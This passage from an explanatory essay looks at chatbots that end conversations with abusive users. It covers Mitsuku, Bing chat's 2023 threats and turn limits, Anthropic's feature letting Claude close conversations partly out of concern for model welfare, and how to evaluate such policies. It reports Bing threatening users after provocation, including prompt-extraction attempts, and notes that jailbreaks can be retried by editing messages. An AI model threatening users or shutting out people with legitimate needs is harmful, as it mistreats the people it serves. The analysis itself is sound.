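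Worswick's account conflicts with the ratings, in which insulting the user ranked lowest. But the raters were applying workplace standards, and Mitsuku's users had come to be entertained. Worswick gives no figures for any of the three policies. A shop would be unwise to copy the last policy, since a screenshot of its bot insulting a customer would spread quickly.

Allowing several warnings makes sense because filters make mistakes. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of a polite customer's messages, and the customer sends 20. The chance of at least one false alarm is

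$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%,$$

but the chance of five or more is only about 1 in 26,000. This assumes that the mistakes are independent. A customer whose surname is on the list of banned words would trigger the filter every time they typed it, and five warnings would only delay the ban.

Microsoft chose a limit that doesn't depend on detecting abuse. In February 2023 it released a chat mode for its search engine Bing. The chat mode produced threats against several users and a declaration of love for a journalist. Some users had provoked it, for instance by trying to extract its hidden instructions. About ten days after the release, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and made the bot end the chat when anyone asked about its feelings. Microsoft said long sessions could confuse the model and lead to a tone the company had not intended. It later raised the limit in stages to 30 turns.

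The five-turn limit was meant to protect users from the bot, and such a limit probably helps, because a short conversation leaves less room for goading. But it also applied to people who had done nothing wrong, and many of them complained that the product had become useless. The same limit would have cut off the average BlenderBot 3 conversation, which lasted about 11 turns, before the halfway point.

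### Letting Claude end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a different reason for a similar power. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that these two models could close conversations in the company's consumer chat products. Anthropic developed the feature mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, though it also mentions safety benefits. It says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, now or in the future, and presents the feature as an easy precaution in case Claude does.

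In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, such as producing sexual content involving minors. It also showed what Anthropic calls a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content. When it was able to end simulated conversations, it tended to end harmful ones, mostly when users persisted after repeated refusals.

Such behaviour is weak evidence of welfare. Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and a model could learn to refuse, write distressed-sounding text and close the conversation without experiencing anything. Anthropic's argument can still hold, because even a small chance of preventing suffering could justify a feature that barely inconveniences users. Its weak point is more likely to be the assumption that the inconvenience is small, which depends on how often the model closes a conversation it should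 have continued.

The rules are meant to keep that cost low:

1. Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed and no productive exchange seems possible, or when the user asks it to.
2. It should not do so when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.
3. The user can't send new messages in the closed conversation but can start another immediately.
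4. The user can also go back, edit an earlier message and continue from there, so that a long conversation isn't lost.

Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, even when discussing very controversial subjects. It is much narrower than Bing's rule, which a polite question about the bot's feelings was enough to trigger.

As a barrier to misuse it is rather weak. Someone whose jailbreak has failed can edit the message and try a different wording.

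### Objections to shutting users out

People who are rude to a chatbot may be in distress, and ending the conversation could punish them for it. Distress was behind the hostility of the lonely Reddit user in Foote and colleagues' study. Anthropic's exception for imminent danger works only if the model detects the danger, and many people are miserable without being in danger. An operator can reduce the harm by including a helpline or a way to reach a person in the closing message.

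Customers with an ordinary problem need a way to reach a person too. In one exchange with a chatbot built for public services, a user complained that it couldn't answer a simple question. The bot offered to connect them to a human, the user swore at it, and the bot called the user rude and said goodbye. The offer was right, but the user still left without an answer. A better rule would be to repeat the offer when the chat closes. To protect its staff, the company could connect the customer by email or let employees end abusive calls.

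Another objection is that users can come back in a new chat or under a new account. How much this matters depends on the aim. If the aim is to interrupt goading, closing a conversation works even if the same person returns, because a new one usually starts without the earlier hostile messages. If the aim is to spare the model distress, closing the conversation ends that exchange, though a persistent user can start another. If the aim is deterrence, a ban on an anonymous website does little more than delay users, which may be enough for a bored teenager but probably not for people like the WildChat users who kept sending the same erotic prompt. A bank can enforce a ban because its customers have to log in, but the ban would cut them off from a service they need.

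There is also little outcome data to settle these arguments. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how often Claude ended conversations, how often it was wrong to, or what users did afterwards, and Worswick offers only his impressions. An operator could compare outcomes with a simple trial. Whenever a conversation met the conditions for closure, the system would randomly either close it or redirect the user once more. The operator would then count how many users in each group came back, how many were abusive again and how many got their problem solved. The operator would have to leave out users who might be in danger and offer them help.

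Such a trial would need about 1,500 abusive conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat abuse from 45% to 40%. That is slightly fewer than Li and colleagues had for most of their strategies. A company with a million conversations a month could finish within days, but a shop with 100 conversations a day, 5% of them abusive, would need about 20 months.
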